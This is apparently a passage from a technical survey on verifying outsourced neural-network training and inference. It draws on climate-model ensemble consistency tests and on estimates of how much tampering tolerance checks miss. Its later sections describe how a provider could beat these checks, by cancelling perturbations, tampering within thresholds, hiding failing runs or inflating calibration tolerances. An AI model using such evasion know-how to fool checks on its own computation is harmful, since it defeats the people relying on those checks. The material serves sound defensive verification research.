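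A verifier can use the same method on its own machines, because two healthy GPUs of the same type should return identical bits from the same deterministic kernel. The provider can also run the test on the GPU that did the disputed work, but a correct result would not settle the matter, since a cheating provider would do the work honestly the second time. It helps if the provider was already recording which GPU handled each task before the dispute, because errors from a defective chip should cluster on that chip, whereas cheating is more likely to cluster on tasks where it saves money.

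Finally, the provider should be able to respond before the verifier reaches a conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. One scored between their bf16 reference and the version with an 8-bit cache. Another, which advertised an 8-bit model, scored close to one. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older chat template (the text a service wraps around each message) with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. They therefore describe a high score as evidence of a different effective specification, not of a degraded model.

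The verifier should send the provider the inputs, the measured discrepancy, the tolerance, and the list of configurations used to build the calibration set, so that the provider can respond usefully. If the provider names a setting that the verifier overlooked, the verifier can replay with it and see whether the discrepancy disappears. The verifier should only accept settings that the provider published or committed to before the dispute, because otherwise a cheat could keep proposing settings until one happened to fit. Missing records also need care, because a refusal, a network failure and a mistake by the verifier all look the same from outside. In the protocol that Alimoğlu proposes, failing to supply the committed data has the same consequence as a failed check, whatever the reason.

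## Consistency tests for climate models on new computers

Climate modellers have the same problem as a verifier, though they don't suspect cheating. A climate model divides the atmosphere, oceans and land into grid cells and calculates how they change over short time steps. When modellers move it to a new supercomputer or update the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), the model may add numbers in a different order, and its output stops matching the old output bit for bit. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a rounding-sized change in temperature grows within a few simulated hours to the size of the errors in real weather analyses. The two runs then have different weather, although neither is wrong.

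A tolerance on the distance between two runs is of little use for checking a climate model on a new computer. In 1997, Rosinski and Williamson proposed one for the first simulated days, based on how fast a tiny temperature change grows on a trusted machine. It stopped working with the fifth version of the Community Atmosphere Model, in which such changes grow past the tolerance within a few time steps. Modellers instead ran about 400 simulated years on the new machine, compared them with a run from a trusted machine, and asked a senior climate scientist to approve the result.

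In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) replaced that judgement with a statistical test of whether the new output could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the old model's output.

### The ensemble test

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado leads its development. The test covers its atmosphere:

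1. On a trusted machine, run the model 151 times for one simulated year. The runs differ only in a random change of about 10^-14 to the starting temperatures. This collection of runs is the ensemble.
2. In each run, average each of 120 output variables over the year and over the globe, which reduces the run to 120 numbers.
3. Standardise each variable by subtracting its ensemble mean and dividing by its ensemble standard deviation, because the variables have very different units.
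4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds combinations of the variables that are uncorrelated with each other and ranks them by how much they vary. Keep the first 50, and record the standard deviation of each one's scores.
5. Run the model three times on the new machine, again with tiny temperature changes, and convert the results into scores with the same means, standard deviations and combinations.
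6. A component fails in a run if its score is more than two standard deviations from zero. Reject the new machine if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The scores are $s = P^{\mathsf T} v$, where v holds the 120 standardised averages and P holds the weights of the combinations. The analysis must have more runs than variables, so the ensemble needed more than 120.

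Step 4 matters because 52 of the variables are highly correlated. Suppose rainfall and cloud cover have a correlation of 0.95, and a new run has rainfall 1.5 standard deviations above average and cloud cover 1.5 below. Each value is normal on its own, but heavy rain with little cloud is very unusual. The component that measures the difference between the two variables has a standard deviation of only 0.22, and the new run's score on it is 2.12, which is 9.5 standard deviations from zero.

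The rule in step 6 looks complicated, but a simpler one would raise too many false alarms. A normally distributed score lies more than two standard deviations from zero 4.6% of the time, so about 90% of honest runs would have at least one of the 50 components outside the limit. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, calculate the false-positive rate of the full rule for normal scores with known standard deviations. With a cut-off of m standard deviations and N components,

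$$r = 2\Phi(-m), \qquad p = 3r^2(1-r) + r^3, \qquad \text{FPR} = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the chance that a component fails in one run and p the chance that it fails in at least two of three. For m = 2 and N = 50, p is 0.6% and the false-positive rate is 0.35%. Baker and colleagues chose the settings by simulation instead and aimed for 0.5%.

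### Changes that passed and failed

Baker and colleagues tried the rule on harmless changes, on changes that climate scientists expected to alter the climate, and on machines where they did not know what to expect:

| Change | Components that failed in at least two runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different compiler, no compiler optimisation, or no multithreading (5 tests) | 0 to 2 | Pass |
| Dust emission factor lowered from 0.55 to 0.45 | 9 | Fail |
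| Nine other physical settings | 24 to 45 | Fail |
| Horizontal diffusion setting | 1 | Pass |
| Six other machine and compiler combinations | 0 to 1 | Pass |
| Three supercomputers: Mira, Blue Waters and Eos | 5, 5 and 4 | Fail |
| Intel compiler 13 or 14, aggressive optimisation | 1 | Pass |
| Intel compiler 15, aggressive optimisation | 38 | Fail |

The diffusion setting passed because it mainly affects small-scale extremes, such as heavy rain, which yearly global averages hide. The 38 failing components suggested a problem with Intel's compiler. Baker and colleagues stopped using it because finding the cause in such a large program would have taken too long. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model Output* treats finding such causes as a separate research problem.

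The test has also found bugs. An early version failed decisively on Mira and passed everywhere else, which led to the discovery of an error in the cloud code that appeared only on machines with Mira's byte order. Later, a new version of the sea-ice model, which was not supposed to change the climate, failed on every supported machine. With three different compilers, 19 or 20 components failed, compared with none or one for the old version. The developers found several errors and some settings that needed retuning.

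The failures on three supercomputers were harder to interpret. Eos failed and Edison passed, although both were the same model of Cray with the same brand of compiler. Baker and colleagues ran seven more sets of three simulations on both Mira and Blue Waters, and compared them with four ensembles built with different compilers or without optimisation. Against each ensemble, some sets passed and others failed, so both machines were close to the limit of what the test accepts.

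### Adding compilers to the ensemble

These borderline failures raised the possibility that the ensemble was too narrow. A tiny temperature change gives each run different weather, but every run executes the same instructions. The ensemble therefore doesn't include any steady shift that another compiler might cause by rounding differently at every step.

*Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2016) studied which runs the ensemble should contain. It recommended 300 or 453 one-year runs, a third from each of three compilers (Intel, GNU and PGI), and found that this mixture classified changes more accurately. *Computing Environment Selection* (Robinson, 2019) planned a separate ensemble of another atmosphere model, AM4, for each combination of compiler and machine, to see whether the spread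 depends on the platform. The standard configuration would have 300 runs and most of the others about 100.

The 2016 study also traced Mira's failure to the fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. Mira passed when the instruction was turned off. A single rounding should be slightly more accurate, so the test had rejected a machine that was working correctly. CESM's developers responded by treating fused multiply-add as a change that should fail the test, but added compiler differences to the ensemble. A verifier makes a similar decision when it chooses which GPUs and inference engines count as honest.

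### Testing after nine time steps

*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) shortened the runs from a year to nine half-hour steps, which cut processor time by a factor of about 70. Most variables had a measurable and well-contained spread by the ninth step, although many modellers had expected the short runs to fail because differences grow quickly in the first steps. The short test uses the global averages of 108 variables at that step instead of over a year.

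To choose the ensemble size, Milroy and colleagues made 801 short runs with different starting temperatures. For each candidate size, they drew 100 random ensembles and tested each one against 100 random sets of 30 runs not in that ensemble. All the runs came from the same program, so every failure was a false alarm. They chose 350 members, the smallest size with a median false-alarm rate below 0.5% and little variation around it.

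They ran each changed version of the model 30 times and applied the rule to all 4,060 possible groups of three runs. The share of groups that fail is more informative than a single pass-or-fail result, but 30 runs make only 10 non-overlapping groups, so a difference such as 0.1% versus 0.7% means little.

The short and one-year tests agreed on 25 changes to the atmosphere model, of which 13 passed and 12 failed. All ten changes to physical settings failed in every group. Fused multiply-add again led to failures. On the Summit cluster at the University of Colorado, 77% of groups failed with it and none failed without it. On another machine, Cheyenne, 92% failed with a set of optimisations that includes it and 2.1% failed without that set.

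Milroy and colleagues then looked for changes on which the two tests disagreed:

| Change | Groups that failed, one-year test | Groups that failed, nine-step test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method for air flow | 2.5% | 100% |
| Less frequent calculation of how winds carry gases and particles | 1.8% | 100% |
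| Horizontal diffusion setting | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| No surface north of 57° N reflects sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Much faster drainage of deep soil water | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The short test detected the diffusion setting that the 2015 test had passed. It also detected the glacier change, which affected only 0.36% of grid cells. At the ninth step, the ice was absorbing more sunlight, and three measures of absorbed sunlight were entirely outside the ensemble's range. Over a year, feedbacks in the atmosphere spread the effect unevenly around the globe, and averaging hid most of it.

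The short test is so sensitive that it rejected the first three changes in the table almost every time, even though they should not affect the long-term climate. Milroy and colleagues recommend running the short test first and the one-year test only if the short one fails. If the one-year test passes, someone who understands the change has to decide whether it matters.

Milroy and colleagues contrived the last two changes to pass the short test and fail the long one, after none of the changes that scientists and engineers suggested had done both. Removing the reflectivity of the far north has almost no effect in the first five hours of 1 January because the region is dark. For slower effects, *Characterizing Internal Variability and Detecting Changes in Model and Computational Parameters* uses a 100-year ensemble to develop tests that need little computation, including one for changes in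 how strongly successive years are related.

### Extending the test to other models

Price-Broncucia and colleagues adapted the short test to MPAS-A, a different global atmosphere model, and wrote a general procedure for choosing the settings:

1. Run a large trial ensemble, with about ten times as many members as there are variables.
2. At each time step, count the variables whose values across the ensemble fail a test for a normal distribution. The count falls as the temperature changes spread through the model. Use the step at which it levels off.
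3. Remove variables that are constant, take only whole-number values or exactly duplicate others.
4. Keep enough components to explain 95% of the variation, and increase the ensemble until that number stops changing.
5. Choose a cut-off and an ensemble size that keep the false-positive rate at about 0.5%.

They also recalculated the settings for CESM 2.3, which has far more output variables than earlier versions:

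| | CESM, 2015 | MPAS-A, 2025 | CESM 2.3, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run length | 1 year | 12 steps | 7 steps |
| Variables | 120 | 43 | 275 |
| Components | 50 | 26 | 130 |
| Cut-off (standard deviations) | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Ensemble size | 151 | 200 | 1,800 |

By the formula above, keeping the old cut-off of 2 with 130 components would give a false-positive rate of about 4.4%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that the new settings worked almost as well on a finer grid, with a rate of 0.6%.

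The ensemble has to be so large because principal component analysis is biased in small samples. It overestimates the variance of the largest components, which hides faults, and underestimates that of the smaller ones, which causes false alarms. With n runs and true variances λ, the expected estimate for component i is approximately

$$\lambda_i\left[1 + \frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\right].$$

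Suppose that, in an ensemble of 151 runs, the first 49 components have much larger variances than the 50th, and the later ones have negligible variances. Each of the 49 lowers the estimated variance of the 50th by about 1/151 of its true value, so the estimate is only 1 − 49/151, or 68%, of the true variance. A limit of two estimated standard deviations is then only 1.64 true standard deviations, and an honest run exceeds it 10% of the time instead of 4.6%.

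On MPAS-A, the test passed runs that used a new compiler, a lower optimisation level, a different number of processor cores, reordered arithmetic, or a new machine without fused multiply-add. In these cases, between 0.1% and 0.44% of groups failed. On the same machine with fused multiply-add, 88% of groups failed. Changing any of four physical settings by 10% in either direction made every group fail.

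The most useful result for a verifier comes from a planted bug. One piece of MPAS-A's code sets a minimum friction in the top three layers of the atmosphere, equal to 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of a constant. Price-Broncucia and colleagues rewrote it correctly in a more general form, then made a second version with a counting error that used 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They compared both with the original code:

| | Correct rewrite | Rewrite with the bug |
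| --- | --- | --- |
| Root-mean-square difference in horizontal wind after 30 steps | 0.12430 | 0.12436 |
| Largest difference in horizontal wind after 30 steps | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Groups that failed the ensemble test | 0.22% | 100% |

An l2 tolerance could not have separated the two versions. After 30 steps, differences at individual grid points probably come mostly from the simulated weather diverging, and it diverges about as far whether rounding or a bug started it. Global averages remove most of that noise, and the ensemble shows how much those averages normally vary.

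Global averages are less suitable for ocean models, which have fewer variables and change more slowly. In the ocean part of CESM, averaging hid the effects of changes. Hu and Hammerling (2015) developed an ocean version of the test that compares new runs with the ensemble using standard scores. The ocean test that CESM adopted makes this comparison at each grid location.

Nobody has yet worked out how to test a whole model in lower precision. Price-Broncucia and colleagues wanted to compare a 32-bit version of MPAS-A with a 64-bit ensemble, but 32-bit numbers near 250, a typical air temperature in kelvin, are about 1.5 × 10^-5 apart. A change of 10^-14 disappears when the computer stores the temperature, so all the 32-bit runs would have been identical.

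### Comparison with neural network verification

In both fields, the choice of honest runs determines what variation is acceptable, so a thousand climate runs that differ only in starting temperature don't show how much fused multiply-add changes the results.

The climate test's main advantage over separate tolerances is that it tests correlated variables jointly. A verifier could do the same by reducing each operator's error to one number and applying principal component analysis across operators. This would catch unusual combinations of errors that are each within tolerance, but the method needs many honest runs. CESM 2.3 uses about 6.5 runs per variable, and at that ratio a network of 1,000 operators would need about 6,500.

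Short segments make both kinds of check more sensitive, but the short climate test also rejects changes that make no long-term difference. A short check on neural network training could do the same, because an early difference may not affect the quality of the finished model.

Unlike replay, the climate test checks only whether a result is typical of the model, so it would accept a run with different weather. A verifier could use a similar test for long training runs, where even honest replays diverge widely, by comparing a run's summary measurements with those from many honest runs. However, doing hundreds of full training runs is practical only for small models, and the test would accept a model trained on slightly different data if its measurements looked normal.

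The biggest difference from tamper detection is that the climate test is meant to catch accidental changes. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say it seems very difficult to make a change that doesn't affect global averages except on purpose, but a cheat would do it on purpose. Someone who knew the rule could add heat in one region and remove the same amount in another, or confine the tampering to two components and make it as large as they liked. They could also make a change that has no effect under the test conditions, as in the dark Arctic example.

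A dishonest provider who supplied the test runs could submit a group that passed and hide the rest. On MPAS-A's new machine with fused multiply-add, 88% of the 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 runs failed, but about 470 passed. Climate modellers have no reason to hide runs, but a verifier guarding against cheating would have to choose the starting conditions itself and insist on seeing every run.

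## Estimating how much tampering a tolerance misses

Honest runs determine only the false accusation rate. In the invented example from the first section, a tolerance of 10^-5 rejects 2.3% of honest runs and accepts 15.9% of tampered ones, whose typical discrepancy is about 3 × 10^-5. If the cheat makes his changes a third as large, the typical discrepancy falls to 10^-5 and the verifier misses half of the tampered runs. If he cuts them to a third again, it misses 84%, while the false accusation rate is still 2.3%.

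The share of tampered runs that a tolerance misses depends on the kind and size of the tampering. The verifier can estimate this share by tampering with its own runs and counting how many pass. For some kinds of tampering, it can also calculate the share from a formula.

### Planting deviations

The verifier starts by listing the deviations that would matter to it, with a way to make each one larger or smaller:

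| Deviation | Size to vary |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer training steps | Steps skipped in each segment |
| Altered training data | Examples replaced in each batch |
| Swapped model | Size of the substitute, and the share of requests it answers |
| Quantised model | Bits per weight, and the share of layers quantised |
| Small targeted edits | Number of values changed, and the size of each change relative to the tolerance |

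Then it does the following:

1. Set the tolerance from honest runs and freeze it.
2. For each deviation, choose a series of sizes, each half the one before, from a size that the check always catches down to one that it never catches. Include a size of zero, where the rejection rate should equal the false accusation rate.
3. Run every size many times, on the same range of GPUs, batch sizes and inputs as the honest runs.
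4. Plot the share of runs rejected against the size of the deviation.
5. Find the smallest size at which the check rejects, for example, 95% of runs.

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if the check rejects all of 59 independent runs with tampering of a given size, the verifier can be 95% confident that the check catches at least 95% of such runs.

Many published tests, including Shi's with faulty kernels and Karvonen and colleagues' with misconfigured servers, plant most faults at a single size. They show whether a check catches a particular fault, but not the size at which the check starts to miss faults.

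In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) planted changes of different sizes in language models. They wanted to detect unannounced changes to a language-model service without re-running anything, but the same procedure can test a tolerance. They made 58 altered versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions had 1 to 512 steps of extra training, either of all the weights or with LoRA. In others, they added random noise to every weight or deleted a fraction of the weights, from 1 in 1,024 up to all of them. For each detector, they compared the original model with itself 1,000 times to measure the honest spread, and with each altered version 1,000 times. When they tested the log probabilities, they mixed the test prompts with random traffic so that the honest spread included the effect of batching.

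They counted a change as reliably detected if the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.9. The smallest share of deleted weights that met this standard depended heavily on the detector:

| What the detector compared | Smallest share of weights deleted |
| --- | --- |
| Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 1/2 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 1/16 |
| Log probabilities of the first token after a one-letter prompt | 1/1,024 or less |

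The last detector caught even the smallest deletion tested, so its limit is unknown. An area of 0.9 is also too low a standard for accusing someone of tampering. If honest and tampered scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with that area catches about 30% of tampered runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 10% at 0.1%.

The unit used to measure the size of the tampering also matters. All three detectors had trouble with LoRA training, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to how little LoRA moves the weights. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights by an l2 distance of 1.4 × 10^-5, about as far as one step of ordinary training (1.3 × 10^-5). A verifier that plotted detection against the number of steps would conclude that its check works for ordinary training and fails for LoRA, but the two curves might look much the same if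 plotted against distance.

Detection limits may not carry over from one model to another. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests a check on compact summaries released by the provider, substituting 8-bit and 4-bit versions for the declared 16-bit model. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the check often caught nearly every substitution at a false-positive rate of 1%. For an 8-bit version of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it caught 45% on general prompts, 11% on mathematics and 4% on code. The verifier should therefore plant deviations in the model it intends to check, using several kinds of input.

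The share of the work that the cheat tampers with also counts as a size. If he tampers with a share π of requests and each audit of a tampered request catches it with probability β, the chance that N audits all miss him is

$$(1-\pi\beta)^N .$$

In the earlier example from Guo and colleagues, with π = 10% and β = 1%, the verifier needed about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of detection. At π = 0.1%, it would need about 300,000. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attacks that cost more than honest work. Both assumptions suit a provider who wants to save money, because cheating on one request in a thousand saves almost nothing, but not someone who wants to change the answers to a few particular questions.

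### A check whose missed fraud rate has a formula

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, describe VeriAttn, a system in which an untrusted GPU computes a model's attention layers and a secure enclave checks the results. To check a claimed matrix product C = AB, the enclave does the following:

1. Draw a secret vector w of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution.
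2. Compute A(Bw) and Cw, which takes far less arithmetic than computing AB.
3. Accept if no entry of the two results differs by more than the tolerance τ.

This works like the randomly weighted version of the checksum test, so equal and opposite changes no longer cancel.

Each row of the error matrix C − AB contributes one number to the comparison. That number is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the l2 length of the row. Let σ be the length of the longest row, which measures the scale of the corruption. The check can pass only if that row's number lies within τ of zero. With m independent vectors, all m checks have to pass, so

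$$P(\text{accept}) \le \left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)-1\right)^m ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose τ is 0.002 and the GPU changes four entries in one row by 0.001 each. The row's length is √4 × 0.001 = 0.002, so τ/σ is 1. A single check accepts the result with probability 2Φ(1) − 1, or 68%, and ten checks all accept it with probability 0.68^10, or about 2.2%. Other sizes give these upper limits on missed fraud:

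| Corruption scale σ | 1 check | 10 checks | 100 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25τ | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.5τ | 95% | 63% | 1% |
| τ | 68% | 2.2% | Below 10^-16 |
| 2τ | 38% | 0.007% | Below 10^-16 |
| 10τ | 8% | 10^-11 | Below 10^-16 |

More checks help a lot when σ is near the tolerance τ, but much less when it is below τ. To catch 95% of corruptions, σ must be at least 16τ with one check, 0.89τ with ten and 0.46τ with a hundred. More checks also make it more likely that an honest rounding error will exceed τ, so the verifier has to calibrate τ for the number of checks it will use.

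The formula doesn't show how large τ is compared with honest rounding error. Chen and colleagues set τ at twice the largest difference they saw in honest runs. Suppose rounding gives every row an error of length r, and the honest runs include 60,000 row comparisons. The largest difference would typically be about 4.3r, so τ would be about 8.6r. Ten checks would then reach 95% detection only for tampering with a row length of at least about 7.6r, and would accept tampering with a row length of 4r about 73% of the time.

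Chen and colleagues planted only one size of fault, a change of 1% to an entry (or 0.01 if the entry was smaller than 1). The enclave caught all 1,000 faults in each of four versions of the test and rejected none of 1,000 honest runs. By the formula, ten checks miss fewer than 0.3% of corruptions once σ reaches 1.3τ, so this result doesn't show how the check behaves when errors are close to the tolerance. Chen and colleagues also found that VeriAttn's outputs closely matched those of ordinary inference, but they compared only honest runs. In their softmax proof, they treat any change within the tolerance as rounding noise rather than as an attack.

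The check for the exponentials in the softmax has another weakness. The enclave raises each claimed exponential to a secret whole-number power, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm, which should equal the sum of the inputs weighted by the same powers. If there are N possible powers, changes to several entries cancel exactly with probability at most 1/N. The enclave then multiplies the remaining difference by a random normal number before comparing it with the tolerance. This seems to make the check worse, because the difference is already a single number. A direct comparison would always reject a difference of twice the tolerance, but one check with the random multiplier passes it 38% of the time.

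### A lower limit for small weight changes

A formula can also show how much any check must miss. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, consider a verifier that sees only the first token of each answer to one prompt. They suppose that someone has moved the weights a small distance ε in a direction h. At a false-positive rate α, the lowest missed fraud rate that any test can reach with n queries is approximately

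$$\Phi\!\left(z_\alpha - \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,S_h\right),$$

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. S_h measures how strongly a change in direction h alters the token probabilities, compared with the random variation from sampling.

For example, if εS_h is 0.1 and α is 1%, the best possible test misses 91% of changes with 100 queries, 63% with 400 and 5% with 1,600. A change half as large needs four times as many queries for the same miss rate.

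The choice of prompt matters even more. As the temperature approaches zero, S_h falls to zero if one token is clearly the most likely, but for almost every direction it grows without limit if two tokens are exactly tied for most likely. A verifier should therefore look for prompts where the top tokens are nearly tied. However, the formula accounts only for sampling noise. Honest differences between GPUs can also change which token wins a near tie, so these prompts would cause more false alarms if the provider changed its hardware.

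### Tampering by someone who knows the thresholds

Planted faults of random size and position underestimate what a careful cheat can do. Yao and colleagues therefore tested TAO against an adversary who knew every threshold and tried to change the model's prediction without exceeding any of them. Under the calibrated thresholds, none of 1,250 attempts succeeded on any of the three models, even when the thresholds were three times their calibrated size. Under the theoretical bounds, they made 2,500 attempts. Each attempt aimed at a particular wrong answer, and the ranges below cover five groups, from the answers closest to the model's own prediction to the furthest:

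| Model | Calibrated thresholds, 1 to 3 times their size | Probabilistic bounds | Worst-case bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The successes under the bounds are evidence that the attack works when it has enough room. The zeros are weaker evidence because the 1,250 attempts came from only 250 inputs, with five targets each. By the rule of three, this attack could still succeed on up to about 1.2% of similar inputs. The zeros are also little evidence of how a better attack would do.

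Yao and colleagues made their test easier to pass by picking each target at random from a fifth of the possible answers. In Qwen3-8B, even the closest targets therefore started about 18 logits behind the model's own choice. The attack narrowed this gap by about 0.8 logits on average at the calibrated size, and by about 2 at three times that size. Both are far short of 18, but many real gaps are much smaller than that. Suppose the share of near ties that Cooper and colleagues measured keeps growing in proportion up to a gap of 0.8, and an adversary can move the runner-up as far as these random targets. The adversary could then change the next token at roughly 5% to 13% of positions. Su and colleagues used nearly tied answers when they attacked their training check, so their finding of no successful attacks is more informative on this point.

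An adversary may also have aims other than changing the top prediction. Suppose a model samples one of two answers, and gives one of them a 10% chance. Raising that answer's logit by 0.8 relative to the other nearly doubles its chance, to about 20%. That would satisfy someone who wanted a chatbot to recommend his product more often, but it would count as a failed attack in the test. Yao and colleagues mention manipulated advertising as a threat, but they tested only for changed predictions.

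They also argue that targeted tampering is unprofitable because it costs the provider much more than the provider earns for the task. This leaves out anything a third party might pay for the altered answer. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Yao and colleagues illustrate their penalty rule with a missed fraud rate of 0.1%. If the verifier instead misses 90% of a particular kind of tampering, and never penalises honest work, the penalty has to be ten times as large as for fraud it always catches, and no penalty is large enough to deter tampering that always passes.

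### Who supplies the calibration runs

All these estimates assume an honest calibration set. Zhang and colleagues, and later Fang and colleagues, forged training proofs that fitted inside tolerances the verifier had already chosen, but a provider who supplies calibration runs can widen the tolerance itself. Rules based on the largest discrepancy in the calibration set are especially easy to manipulate, because a single run can set the result. Suppose the tolerance is three times the largest discrepancy, and 49 honest runs have discrepancies of up to 10^-5. If a provider adds one run with a discrepancy of 10^-3, the tolerance rises from 3×10^-5 to 3×10^-3. Because some GPUs really are noisier than others, the verifier can't tell from the tolerance alone whether manipulation or hardware caused the increase.

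In TAO, the model's owner publishes the thresholds. This works if the owner has no stake in the outcome, but an owner who also sells inference would benefit from loose thresholds. The adversarial test doesn't cover this case, because Yao and colleagues assume that everyone except the provider follows the protocol. Even an entirely honest committee would accept tampering that fits within inflated thresholds, because its members settle disputes by comparing results with the published thresholds.

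The best remedy is for the verifier to run the calibration itself, on inputs it chooses and GPUs it controls. If it doesn't own the provider's type of GPU, it can rent one from an unrelated company. This costs more, and the verifier may still not be able to reproduce a provider's private inference engine. In that case it has to use the provider's runs for calibration and check them.

Committing to the thresholds before any work starts, as in TAO, also helps because nobody can then change them during a dispute. But it doesn't correct thresholds that were wrong from the start, such as inflated ones.

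Whoever calibrates the thresholds should therefore publish the raw discrepancies too, along with the inputs, GPU types and software versions. Anyone can then recompute the thresholds with each run left out in turn, see which run sets them, and repeat that run first. If a provider has inflated one of 50 runs, repeating 10 at random has only a 20% chance of finding it, but repeating the run that sets the thresholds finds it at once.

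Yao and colleagues would update the thresholds when a new GPU or library produces differences outside them, so a dishonest provider could deliberately create such differences to get a wider tolerance. Before accepting an update, the verifier should reproduce the differences on its own copy of the new configuration. It should then repeat the tests with planted deviations, because the old detection limits no longer apply.
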